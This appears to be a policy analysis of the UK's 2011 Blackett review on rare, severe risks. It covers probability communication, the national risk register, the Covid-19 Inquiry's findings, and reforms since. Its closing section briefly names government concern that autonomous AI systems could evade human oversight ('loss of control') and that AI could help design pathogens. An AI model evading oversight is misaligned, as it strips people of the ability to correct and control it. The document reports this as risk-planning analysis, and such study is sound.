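
The daily average is correct, although the total comes from three years before the crash. The source for the reaction is a news release on a safety charity's website, and calls for a new law do not measure public feeling. Most of the victims were children, and the crash drew attention to a specific fault with a known remedy. Either fact could explain the response without any special dread of group deaths. The response was also not necessarily irrational, since one crash can reveal a fault that thousands of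 unrelated accidents do not.

### From annual odds to the chance over a period

Beddington used a more specific technique, which does not appear in the review's chapter on communication. He told the House of Lords in 2020 that the risk register described risks in terms such as one in 100 years or one in 200 years. For individual scenarios, he had found it "really effective" to ask instead how likely the country was to go five or ten years without such an event.

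Beddington (2013), in *Threats and opportunities*, a set of slides from his last months as GCSA, applied the idea to a period of 20 years, noting that the register looked only five years ahead. He counted six flu pandemics in 120 years, which is an average of 5% a year. If p is the annual chance, the chance of at least one event in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the annual chance of a pandemic is 5%, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, which Beddington rounded to about 65%. The table gives the same calculation for other periods. For a solar storm, the annual chance is calculated from his estimate of a 20% chance in 20 years.

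| Event | In one year | In 5 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu pandemic | 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| Solar storm like that of 1859 | 1.1% | 5% | 20% | 43% |
| Any 1-in-200-year event | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 22% |
| Icelandic eruption like Laki in 1783 | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

The formula assumes that the annual chance stays constant and that what happens in one year does not affect the next, but neither is quite true. Solar storms roughly follow an 11-year cycle, and more travel may make pandemics more frequent. Six events are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If pandemics occur at random, six in 120 years is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual rate between about 2% and 11%. The chance of at least one pandemic in 20 years could then be between 31% and 89%.

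The calculation also counts the mild pandemic of 2009 the same as a very deadly one, although Beddington's slide described severity as "highly variable". A minister who hears "64%" straight after a description of the reasonable worst case could easily take it for the probability of that case.

### Does a longer period change what people do?

Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther ran six online experiments to test whether stating a risk over a longer period changes people's decisions to insure. Participants received $95 of play money, with one in 100 playing for real money, and repeatedly chose between paying a small insurance premium and running a 1% risk of a large loss. Some were told the risk was 1% a year, and others were told the equivalent, a 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 years.

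In the flood insurance experiment, with 2,076 participants, the 30-year figure raised the share who bought insurance in the first round by 15.2 percentage points, from about 62%. Among residents of flood-prone American counties, the increase was only 5.7 points. More of them already bought insurance with the annual figure (72%), which left less room for an increase. For these residents, the effect also disappeared in the round after a simulated flood.

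Lengthening the period beyond five years added little. Compared with the annual figure, a five-year figure raised purchases by 14.1 points, a 30-year figure by 17.3 and a 200-year figure by 16.8, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant. It therefore makes more sense for advisers to match the period to the decision than to lengthen it until the number looks frightening. They could use five years for a stockpile that expires after five, or fifty for a sea wall that will last that long.

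The 30-year figure is not clearly an improvement. In most of these experiments the premium equalled the average loss, so buying insurance was no better on average than going without, and the new wording changed people's choices without giving them any new facts. An adviser could use it to push a minister towards spending as easily as to inform one. Showing both figures is fairer. Flood-prone residents who saw both bought insurance slightly more often than those who saw only the annual figure, and slightly less often than those who saw only the 30-year one.

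The experiments also gave people the chance that a loss would happen, whereas Beddington asked about the chance of escaping one. A 64% chance of a pandemic is the same as a 36% chance of avoiding one, but people may respond to the two differently. Beddington's evidence that the second version works on ministers is his own experience.

### Return periods, percentages and words

A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year, but the phrase suggests that such floods come on a schedule. In *Expressing Flood Likelihood* (2017), Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn tested whether this wording misleads people. According to the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, they gave 243 students a diagram of flood levels on an imaginary creek, labelled with return periods, percentages or only letters. They told some students that the last 10-year flood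 had happened the year before, and others that it had happened ten years before.

Students who saw return periods thought a flood more likely if there had not been one for ten years, as if it were due. Those who saw only letters thought a flood more likely if one had just happened. Percentages produced the least bias of either kind, though people still tended to overestimate the risk. A second experiment, with 803 people online, showed the same pattern. This is a good reason for a government that wants steady support for flood defences to drop return periods, because people who have just had a "100-year flood" may think they are safe for a century.

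Words such as "rare" and "unlikely" are even less precise. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. By contrast, the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people associated "unlikely" with outcomes that never happen.

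Organisations often publish a table of what their probability words mean, but few readers consult it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. Putting the official range in brackets after the word raised this to 66%. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made no substantial difference.

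Officials may not need the words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports a later experiment with 1,202 people, in which numerical ranges alone also worked better than words alone. If officials want to keep both, the European guidance suggests that putting the number first has an advantage, since readers give most weight to whichever comes first. "A 20% chance (unlikely)" led to more balanced answers than "unlikely (20% chance)".

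### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts express likelihood using the seven fixed terms of the probability yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). "Remote chance" means above zero and up to about 5%, "highly unlikely" means about 10% to 20%, and "realistic possibility" means about 40% to just under 50%. One aim is to stop analysts writing that something "might happen", which implies a judgement without stating it. In its *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, the government also tells analysts to make clear how good their information is, much as GRADE does for medical evidence.

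The yardstick suits questions such as whether an army will attack next month, where 4% and 0.01% both mean "probably not" and the difference rarely matters. The difference matters a great deal for catastrophes. An analyst would call both probabilities a remote chance, but if an event would do £10 billion of damage, the average loss is £400 million at 4% and £1 million at 0.01%.

The public risk register partly avoids this problem. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that assessors use the yardstick for malicious risks such as terrorism, then convert the result to a percentage and a score from 1 to 5 to plot all risks on one matrix. The percentage bands separate rare events better than the words do. The Record's *UK explains likelihood of catastrophic cyberattacks* reports that the 2023 register put the chance of a civil nuclear accident below 0.2% and the chance of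 a national electricity transmission system failure at 1% to 5%. "Remote chance" would cover both, although the second is at least five times as likely.

The lowest band, below 0.2%, is still wide enough that two risks in it could differ in likelihood by a factor of 40. Under guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), hazards qualified for the NRA if they had at least a 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) chance of occurring in five years. Guidance for the later NSRA, also published by the Inquiry, generally requires at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, which is equivalent to the same 1 in 20,000 over five years.

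A simple remedy would be to print the estimate itself, for example "about 1 in 2,000 over five years", with a range. Government could also use its terms more consistently. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes every risk in the register as a "realistic possible" version of events, but intelligence analysts use "realistic possibility" to mean nearly an even chance.

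### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Officials may hesitate to publish a range because they expect people to see it as a sign of incompetence. David Spiegelhalter, the statistician on the Blackett panel, later helped to test this in four experiments with 4,249 people in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first, some participants read only that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others read the same figure with either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

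Across the four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The researchers then tested a range in a live BBC News article on unemployment. Among 1,531 readers who answered questions, it made no significant difference to trust in the figure or the statisticians.

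The results were similar during the Covid-19 pandemic, a less calm subject than unemployment. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. In a second experiment, 2,309 people in the UK read estimates of current or future daily deaths. Ranges had no significant effect on trust, although the range for future deaths was wide, from 371 to 1,081.

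However, Kerr and colleagues mention another pandemic study, in which people who saw a range for future deaths trusted scientists less than those who saw a single number. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports earlier studies in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

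More importantly for rare catastrophes, neither team tested ranges as wide as experts often give. A reader may accept that deaths will fall between 371 and 1,081, but lose patience with a risk between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Both teams also measured trust straight after people had read the figure. A range probably helps most later, when the outcome differs from the central estimate and the adviser has already said that it might. Even so, the results are a good reason to replace "there is some uncertainty" with numbers wherever experts can supply them.

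### Candour and alarm

A severe planning figure creates a harder problem, because people may believe it too readily. Ministers could hardly have kept the figure of 65,000 deaths secret in 2009, since planners in every region needed it, and if it had leaked, the secrecy would have looked like a cover-up. But the disclaimer published with the figure did not stop people from misreading it.

The UK government still relies on much the same disclaimer. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) states that its worst cases "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". This is true, but readers still get only one number, with no indication of what is more likely, and many will remember it without the disclaimer.

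Withholding severe figures until an emergency would make the problem worse, because people would first hear them when they were most frightened. In its foreword to the 2023 register, the Cabinet Office argued for being "more open than ever" because government cannot tackle these risks alone. But this openness does not reach everyone, since the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is aimed at businesses, voluntary groups and other practitioners, with a short guide for newcomers.

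It is better to publish the severe figure alongside a milder expected one, and to say what would change them. In July 2009, officials could have said that hospitals and councils were preparing for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu, that about 30 people had died so far, and that the final toll, by a rough estimate, might be below a thousand. They could also have said when they would publish the next estimate, and that the worst-case figure would fall if many people turned out to have had the virus without noticing.

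If a deadly second wave had followed, such a rough estimate would have looked complacent, and some people might have ignored advice because of it. That is a reason to give the lower figure as a range and to tie the advice to the severe case, for example by asking people with symptoms to stay at home even though most will recover. The lower figure is still worth including, because people who hear only the worst case will guess what is likely with less information than the officials had.

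## Were the recommendations carried out, and did they help in the pandemic?

None of the eleven recommendations had a deadline or a test of completion, so judging whether they were carried out depends on evidence from two former chief scientists, later guidance on compiling the national risk assessment, and people who examined the assessment after Covid-19. Between 2011 and 2019, the government brought many more scientists into the process and began to consider linked risks, but it did little about near misses or moving money towards prevention. When Covid-19 arrived, the assessment had entries for a very severe influenza pandemic and for a small outbreak of a new disease, but none for a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

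### What had government adopted by 2019?

In December 2020 Beddington told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that government had implemented "some" of the recommendations. He based this on evidence that Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office had already given. He singled out recommendation 5, on probabilistic analysis, which he thought government had followed "to some extent". Beddington had left office in 2013 and called himself "yesterday's man", so his answer is weak evidence of what government did after that.

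The evidence is much better for the recommendations on expert scrutiny (1 and 8). In 2011 MPs were surprised that the GCSA had no formal part in approving the assessment. In October 2013 Walport, Beddington's successor, wrote to the Prime Minister recommending that he approve that year's edition. Walport also attended a presentation on it to the Cabinet, and co-signed the foreword to the 2016 edition with the Minister for the Cabinet Office.

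By 2019, according to Cabinet Office guidance, ten expert groups were reviewing the "most cross-cutting" risks. The groups drew on universities and companies as well as government, and their subjects included cyber attack, natural hazards, the economy and human behaviour. No group dealt only with infectious disease, although the one on human welfare or the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may have covered it.

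The scientific advice group that Francis Maude promised for the 2012 assessment is harder to trace. Neither Beddington nor Walport mentioned it to the Lords, and none of the ten groups in 2019 had that name. Officials may have set it up and later replaced it with specialist groups, but it is unclear from Maude's promise whether it ever met.

There is also little sign of the databases of experts proposed in recommendation 9. The 2019 guidance encouraged departments to work with experts and listed the kinds they might consult "where appropriate". Government already expected departments to consult a range of experts in 2011, and a department could still choose to ask only a few.

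Officials nominally adopted recommendation 11, on linked and compounding risks. The 2019 guidance defined "linked" risks as ones that share a cause or cause one another, and "compound" risks as ones where the first makes the second much more harmful. The review had instead classed a chain of hazards as compounding. Each entry in the assessment listed linked and compound risks, but officials scored only single events, so a combination could not appear on the matrix however likely it was. In July 2019, about six months before Covid-19 reached Britain, Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Katharine Hammond, director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, saying that the method did not capture these connections well enough. She agreed that it was something to explore.

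The recommendations on managing risk (2, 4 and 6) seem to have had the least effect. Walport complained in his 2013 letter that government made too little use of the assessment for prevention. He repeated this to officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. In March 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment thought it "admirable" to support decisions about prevention, but said this should not "reduce the agility of the document".

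No one reliably checked that precautions existed, which was the least that recommendation 4 required. Between 2008 and 2019, successive assessments stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread from Asia in 2002 and 2003. The Inquiry asked for the plan but received only an interim plan that the Health Protection Agency had written in December 2003, and a 2014 plan for MERS, a related disease, that Public Health England had marked as an internal document. The Inquiry was not satisfied that a UK-wide plan had ever existed, a problem that anyone reviewing the assessments at the time could have found by asking to read the plan.

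| Recommendations | Position by 2019 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8: outside experts, scrutiny of the NRA | Largely adopted | GCSA co-signed the 2016 edition; ten expert groups |
| 9: databases of experts | Unclear | Guidance left the choice of experts to departments |
| 3: warning systems | Partly adopted | Met Office space weather service |
| 5: probabilistic analysis | Partly adopted | Beddington's account |
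| 10: supplementary methods | Mostly dropped | Beddington found the alternative scheme too complicated |
| 11: linked and compounding risks | Partly adopted | Officials listed them but did not score them |
| 2, 4 and 6: spending, precautions, near misses | Little sign of adoption | Walport's letters; the missing SARS plan |
| 7: communication | Partly adopted | An expert group on behavioural science |

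The entry for recommendation 7 gives more credit than the evidence supports. The UK government's *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition* (2012) mentions a planned review of risk communication, but neither that plan nor a group of behavioural scientists shows that the public understood the register better.

### Which changes did the review cause?

The best-documented change, the GCSA's larger role, began before the review. Beddington told the Lords that GO-Science had hardly been involved in developing the risk matrix when he arrived in 2008, but that "after a couple of years, it was happening". The panel first met around that time. In March 2011, MPs called for the GCSA to approve the science in the assessment. Maude promised the advice group in a debate on the MPs' report, four months before the review appeared. The volcanic and space weather entries that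 appeared in the public register in 2012 came from the 2011 assessment, which officials had drafted before the review was published.

The review is more likely to have influenced the treatment of linked and compounding risks, because the 2019 guidance uses almost the same two terms. But this evidence is not conclusive, since both terms are common among risk researchers. The review's main effect was probably to give Beddington and his successor, Walport, a document that supported changes they already wanted. They succeeded when they pressed hard for changes that cost little, such as expert scrutiny. Walport pressed just as hard for prevention, which would have cost a great deal, but he did not succeed.

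### What did the assessments say about pandemics?

The three assessments before Covid-19 each had two reasonable worst cases for infectious disease. The Inquiry compiled the figures below, in which "casualties" means people harmed but not killed.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | New infectious disease: deaths | New infectious disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
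| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a quarter of the deaths in the 2019 influenza scenario but a thousand times the number in the scenario for a new disease. Planners had therefore imagined a disaster this large, but only from influenza.

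The public register gave the same impression. The 2017 edition projected "100 fatalities" from a new infectious disease, a figure the House of Lords committee later cited in criticising the government. Another pre-pandemic edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*, reported that experts agreed another influenza pandemic was highly probable. It gave a low likelihood of a new disease spreading to the UK, although scientists had identified more than 30 new or newly recognised infections worldwide in 25 years.

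When Matt Hancock became Health Secretary in July 2018, he received a briefing note that gave the chance of an influenza pandemic as 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. This estimate was rough but reasonable, and officials treated the risk as the most serious facing the country.

The two scenarios also made different assumptions about government action. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus. The scenario for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Planners therefore had reason to prepare contact tracing for about 2,000 patients, and to prepare hospitals and mortuaries for a disease that infected half the country, but neither scenario gave them reason to prepare contact tracing for millions.

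### Why did planning follow influenza?

There were good scientific reasons to put influenza first. Walport explained to the Lords that its genome is in fragments, which different strains can exchange as they pass between people, pigs and birds, so new strains appear regularly. SARS, by contrast, was mainly infectious when patients were at their sickest, which made them easier to find and isolate. The Inquiry accepted that experts throughout the Western world had rated influenza the greatest large-scale threat to health, and that it still is.

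The health department's mistake was to use SARS to represent every other new disease. In February 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, which advised the department, described an outbreak like SARS as likely but warned that it could not yet put a figure on either the likelihood or the impact. The department then based its worst case solely on data from SARS. A minister who saw the resulting low figure of 200 deaths on the form could not have known that the committee had not estimated how much worse an outbreak might be. An Italian flag or a GRADE rating, both of which the Blackett panel had suggested, would at least have shown that the evidence was limited.

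The assessment's own rules probably made matters worse. According to the Cabinet Office's 2019 guidance, officials tried to avoid scenarios with very similar consequences, and could set a risk aside if its impact resembled that of a more likely one. A severe coronavirus pandemic would fill hospitals and mortuaries much as influenza would, and most experts thought it less likely, so under these rules it would have looked like a duplicate. The Inquiry found that officials assumed the influenza scenario represented all pandemics, though it cites no case in which someone proposed a coronavirus pandemic and was turned down.

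A similar rule may explain why the assessment lacked an aviation entry in 2009. A mortuary plan written for influenza also works for a coronavirus. But the influenza plans were for coping with the disease, not stopping its spread, so they did not provide the laboratories and staff needed for contact tracing.

Money and time also mattered. Hammond told the Inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity". The same pressure limited the range of exercises. Officials planned Exercise Cygnus, a test of the response to pandemic influenza, for October 2014, but the Ebola outbreak in west Africa delayed the main part until 2016. Walport defended the choice of influenza by saying that "you have to exercise something" and that it was the most probable disease. He had chaired a practice meeting of SAGE for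 the exercise and commissioned guidance for SAGE that included a disease more like smallpox, with a much higher death rate than Covid-19. The government therefore had a wider range of scenarios on paper, but they were not in the document that determined what departments prepared for.

### What did the Covid-19 Inquiry find?

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her first report on 18 July 2024. She found "serious errors on the part of the State" (*Chairs statement M1*, 2024) and made ten recommendations. She also identified five flaws in risk assessment, several of which correspond closely to advice the government received in 2011.

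| Flaw the Inquiry found | Nearest advice in the Blackett review |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on one scenario, influenza | Consider "a broad range of scenarios" |
| Planning for the disease's effects, not for stopping its spread | Review whether precautions work (recommendation 4) |
| Too little thought about how one risk leads to another | Consider linked and compounding risks (recommendation 11) |
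| Neglect of long-term risks and vulnerable people | Consider how well the country can adapt over 20 to 30 years |
| Weak connection between assessment and capability | Find the point at which protection fails (reverse stress testing) |

The match is loose for prevention and for vulnerable people, about whom the review said almost nothing, but close for linked risks. The Inquiry's example of linked risks is an epidemic that leads government to close businesses and then borrow to support them, which leaves less money for health care. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic planning noted that the assessments still contained no full analysis of measures such as lockdown, which had partly accounted for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. The response therefore caused part of the harm, as it had when regulators closed airspace in 2010.

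Several witnesses and departments described Covid-19 as a "black swan", too unlikely for anyone to foresee. The examples cited in the Inquiry's notes include submissions for GO-Science, which had published the Blackett review. Hallett rejected the description. She concluded that after SARS and MERS, another coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable, even at pandemic scale, and that the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had made a "fundamental error" in leaving it out. Her conclusion fits the review's claim that experts can identify most rare, severe risks, but it also shows that identifying a risk is not enough to get it into a plan.

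Hallett also criticised the advice itself, finding that advisers had too little freedom to dissent, that outsiders rarely challenged them and that groupthink had weakened their work. She recommended regular use of red teams, which the Blackett report had covered in a few lines, and an independent statutory body to examine how prepared the country is. In 2020, Lord Robertson had asked Walport whether groupthink explained the focus on influenza. Walport replied that scientists had given plenty of advice about other infections, and pointed to the group government had set up to advise on new respiratory viruses. The caveat from the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens supports him. The focus seems to have narrowed mostly after scientists had given their advice, when officials had to put a single figure in each box, although a bolder committee might have objected to how the department used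 its advice.

Health is devolved to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so their governments could have provided a second opinion on the UK assessment. None of them did, and all four governments planned on the same assumptions. Scottish officials took the UK assessment and replaced its population figures with Scottish ones, Wales had no national risk register of its own, and Northern Ireland did not update its assessment between 2013 and January 2020.

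The Inquiry published the Blackett review as evidence and released its executive summary separately. However, the chapter on risk assessment in the Inquiry's report does not mention the review, even in its notes. The earliest warnings the chapter cites about prevention are in Walport's letters, and the earliest about linked risks is in Vallance's 2019 letter. The chapter therefore does not discuss why advice on several of the same faults had achieved so little since 2011.

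### How has the assessment changed since the pandemic?

Reform began well before Hallett reported. In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the method behind the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The Inquiry calls this the assessment's first external review, although the Blackett panel had looked at the NSRA's predecessor. The government called the Academy's review "semi-independent". The Academy proposed several scenarios for each risk and a chart of impact against preparedness. It also called for a cross-government study of how risks connect, which the Blackett panel had requested ten years earlier. The Academy reported that officials themselves recognised this as "a key element that is missing".

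The House of Lords committee reported in December 2021 that the assessment had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and was not rigorous enough to justify the confidence people placed in it. Hilton had made a similar complaint in evidence based on twelve interviews with civil servants. The committee wanted the assessment to include several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, scenarios in which one failure sets off others, and a matrix of impact against vulnerability. It also wanted officials to group risks by Renn's classes, apparently the scheme that Beddington had told the committee was too complicated to adopt.

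The committee asked for a five-year horizon, plus a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, low-likelihood risks and the most significant ones. The test in the 2019 assessment was only whether a risk was credible within two years, although the Blackett panel had already thought five years too short for some purposes. The horizon greatly affects how likely a rare risk appears. If a pandemic has a 3% chance of occurring each year, the chance is about 6% over two years, 14% over five and 37% over fifteen.

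In its March 2022 *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*, the UK government agreed to use several scenarios where these would reduce uncertainty or call for a different response, to look up to five years ahead where possible, and to update risks continuously. It kept a two-year limit for malicious risks because it thought longer forecasts were too uncertain. It promised to give Renn's classes "due consideration" but did not commit to 15-year assessments. It postponed a decision on the committee's proposal for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience.

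The committee wanted companies that run essential services to report near misses to their regulators, who would publish a yearly summary. This was one of two recommendations that ministers rejected outright. They answered that operators could already report significant incidents through existing channels. But a near miss is by definition not a significant incident, so it may never be reported through those channels. This rejection was the closest the government came to a decision on the subject of recommendation 6.

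The Inquiry welcomed the broader pandemic scenarios in the 2022 assessment but found no apparent reference there to interconnected risks. In January 2025, the UK government (2025) replied that it had added an analysis of linked risks in 2023, and that ministers and senior officials were already using a digital version of the assessment to see how risks connect. It "broadly" agreed with Hallett's recommendations but kept two features she had criticised. A single reasonable worst case would remain the benchmark for building general capabilities, and one department would still lead on each risk, although the Cabinet Office would do more on catastrophic ones.

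| Feature | 2019 assessment | Present assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Two years | Two to five years |
| Scenarios | One scored scenario per risk, with notes on variations | Departments must consider several; the worst case remains the benchmark |
| Impact scale | Stops at 5 | Still stops at 5 |
| Updating | New edition every few years | Several times a year |
| Expert challenge | Ten groups reviewing the widest-ranging risks | Expert groups, and an outside review of the method in 2021 |
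| Linked risks | Listed but not scored | Analysed since 2023 and mapped digitally |
| Chronic risks | In the same assessment as emergencies | In a separate assessment |

Separating acute from chronic risks solved a problem of method. In 2019 officials had to describe a continuing harm such as modern slavery as an event, by writing a scenario in which it grew worse over a set period. The new chronic risk assessment covers challenges that build up over time, such as climate change and resistance to antibiotics, and the government published a version in July 2025. The danger is that departments will read the two assessments separately. Poor public health is a chronic problem, but it also makes a pandemic deadlier, and the Inquiry criticised planners partly for not connecting the two. However, the government said in its reply that sharing the new assessment will help departments consider such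 interactions.

The impact scale has changed less. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government gives pandemics a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5% to 25%. The entry now includes unknown pathogens, or "disease X", and assumes that up to half the population would have symptoms. The old estimate of 3% a year comes to about 14% over five years. If the new range also covers five years, officials have added to the diseases in the entry without changing how likely they think a pandemic is. They also rate a national power outage as catastrophic and have raised the failure of water supplies to that score. The scale still cannot show which of the three would be worst, an objection Lord Rees raised in 2020.

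It is too early to judge some of the government's promises. It promised to test, by 2026, the Academy's proposal to rate risks by preparedness instead of likelihood, but the 2026 register still uses likelihood and impact. It planned a pandemic exercise for 2025, and its autumn 2024 budget announced £460 million for pandemic preparedness and health protection. In July 2025 it also published a Resilience Action Plan, according to the UK government's later reply to the Inquiry's second report. The money may prove the most important of these measures, but only a serious emergency or a demanding exercise will show whether the country is better prepared.

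### Was the advice wrong, ignored or followed without effect?

The answer differs between recommendations. Recommendation 6, on near misses, was sound, but government ignored it, and this did some harm. SARS was the kind of event it describes, a new virus that spread between countries and that health services only just contained. Reviewing SARS as a near miss would have meant asking what would have happened if containment had failed. The health department instead took the contained outbreak as its worst case, even though the outbreak would have been larger without containment.

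Such a review would have justified an entry for a coronavirus pandemic in the NRA, even without knowing the true likelihood. Suppose that a dangerous new coronavirus appears once a decade, roughly as SARS and MERS did, and that only one in a thousand causes a pandemic, an invented and deliberately low fraction. The chance of a coronavirus pandemic in five years is then about 1 in 2,000, ten times the NRA's threshold of 1 in 20,000. If the fraction were one in ten, the chance would be about 5%.

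Government followed the advice on outside experts, but this did not correct the entry that mattered most. Officials may have overruled experts who raised the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic, or the experts may have checked the figures they were given without asking what was missing. The minutes of the groups that reviewed the disease scenarios for the 2016 and 2019 assessments could show which happened. If the experts objected, government needed a rule that obliged it to answer them. Otherwise, it needed people with a different task, such as a red team asked to find what could overwhelm the health service.

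Advice that was plainly wrong is harder to find. Recommendation 5 comes closest to conflicting with later thinking, because the Academy and the Inquiry wanted likelihood to have less influence on priorities. Beddington's two successors agreed that the focus on likelihood had been an error. But the panel wanted probabilities for a range of outcomes, and the pandemic assessment gave one probability for one scenario. The pandemic is therefore not a fair test of the panel's method. The review's more serious fault was that it made no recommendation about the reasonable worst case, although MPs had asked about it. The choice of worst case turned out to be the weakest part of the assessment.

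Even a perfect entry might not have changed much. Lord Robertson pointed out that an influenza pandemic would also have required protective equipment, and asked how Britain had got that so badly wrong. Walport referred him to the health department. Government had rated pandemic influenza its highest risk for about fifteen years. If it had bought and maintained what its influenza scenario called for, it would probably have done the same for a coronavirus. Otherwise, adding a coronavirus scenario would have achieved little without a change in how departments pay for precautions. Comparing stocks, staff and laboratory capacity in January 2020 with what the influenza scenario required would show whether government had made those preparations. The Inquiry found that assessments had too little connection to capabilities, which suggests that it had not.

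Walport also thought that the countries that coped best with Covid-19 were generally those with recent experience of something similar. If he is right, outbreaks may persuade governments to spend money, which documents seldom do. Britain's success with the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine fits this pattern. After Ebola and other outbreaks, the government funded a network for vaccine research, and a group at Oxford developed a MERS vaccine that became the basis of the one for Covid-19. Walport listed the national risk register among the influences on this work, but not the Blackett review.

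## Can the review's methods be used to assess catastrophic AI risk?

The Blackett review does not discuss artificial intelligence (AI), but other writers later applied the idea of a high impact low probability risk to it. UK officials now have to fit AI into a process they built for floods, epidemics and attacks. They are concerned that people could use AI to carry out an attack, for instance by designing a more dangerous pathogen. They are also concerned that autonomous AI systems could evade human oversight and do great harm themselves, which they call loss of control. The review's methods help with both risks, but they work better for AI-enabled attacks, because planners already know a good deal about the effects of cyber attacks and epidemics.

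### How AI came into the discussion

Walport's 2014 annual report as GCSA was about innovation and risk. Four members of the Blackett panel (David Spiegelhalter, Judith Petts, Trevor Maynard and Scott Steedman) wrote for the accompanying volume of evidence, the Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014), and Elizabeth Surkovic worked on both that volume and the Blackett review. But two Oxford researchers who had not been on the panel wrote the chapter on AI.

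Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, discussed AI and engineered pathogens as risks that might end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They argued that humanity's long survival is reassuring about natural disasters but not about new technology. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting that long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, or about 2%, so the natural risk is probably lower than that. There is no comparable record for machines that have not been built yet. Beckstead and Ord therefore asked government to include long-term risks from AI in its horizon scanning. In his foreword, Walport describes the chapters as their authors' personal views, so publishing them does not show that his office agreed.

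Ord returned to the subject in *Future Proof* (2021), written with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The report proposed regular red-teaming in government and better tracking of progress in AI research. Hilton drew on the Blackett review more directly in his evidence to the House of Lords committee. He complained that the national assessment's two-year horizon left out risks from new technologies, and he urged officials to adopt the review's suggestion of giving both a probability and a score for the quality of the evidence. The committee took evidence on AI as one of its case studies. In 2023, the Government Office for Science published a paper on the future risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models.

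### AI in the national risk registers

The government has treated AI as a chronic risk in every edition of the public register since 2023.

| Document | Treatment of AI | Loss of control | AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 register | Short entry under chronic risks | Not named in the AI entry | Not named in the AI entry |
| 2025 register | One of 26 chronic risks | No acute risk has this title | General entries for cyber and biological attack |
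| 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis | Four-page entry | Not named in the AI entry | Linked to acute cyber and biological attack |
| Guide to the 2026 register | Chronic risk that can worsen acute ones | Not named among the significant risks | AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier |

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* gives misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of what AI might cause. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* is more alarming, warning that AI could advance faster than safety measures and that people might use frontier AI to design biological weapons. But its long-term uncertainties are about jobs and an arms race between countries, not about whether people could keep control of AI systems.

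In February 2026, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, was asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He did not promise that it would, but pointed to the chronic risks and to a separate AI Risk Register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include such scenarios (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government has therefore considered loss of control, but apparently not in the public register, which ranks AI's dangers alongside pandemics and power cuts. The classified assessment may contain more, since officials leave some sensitive risks out of the public version.

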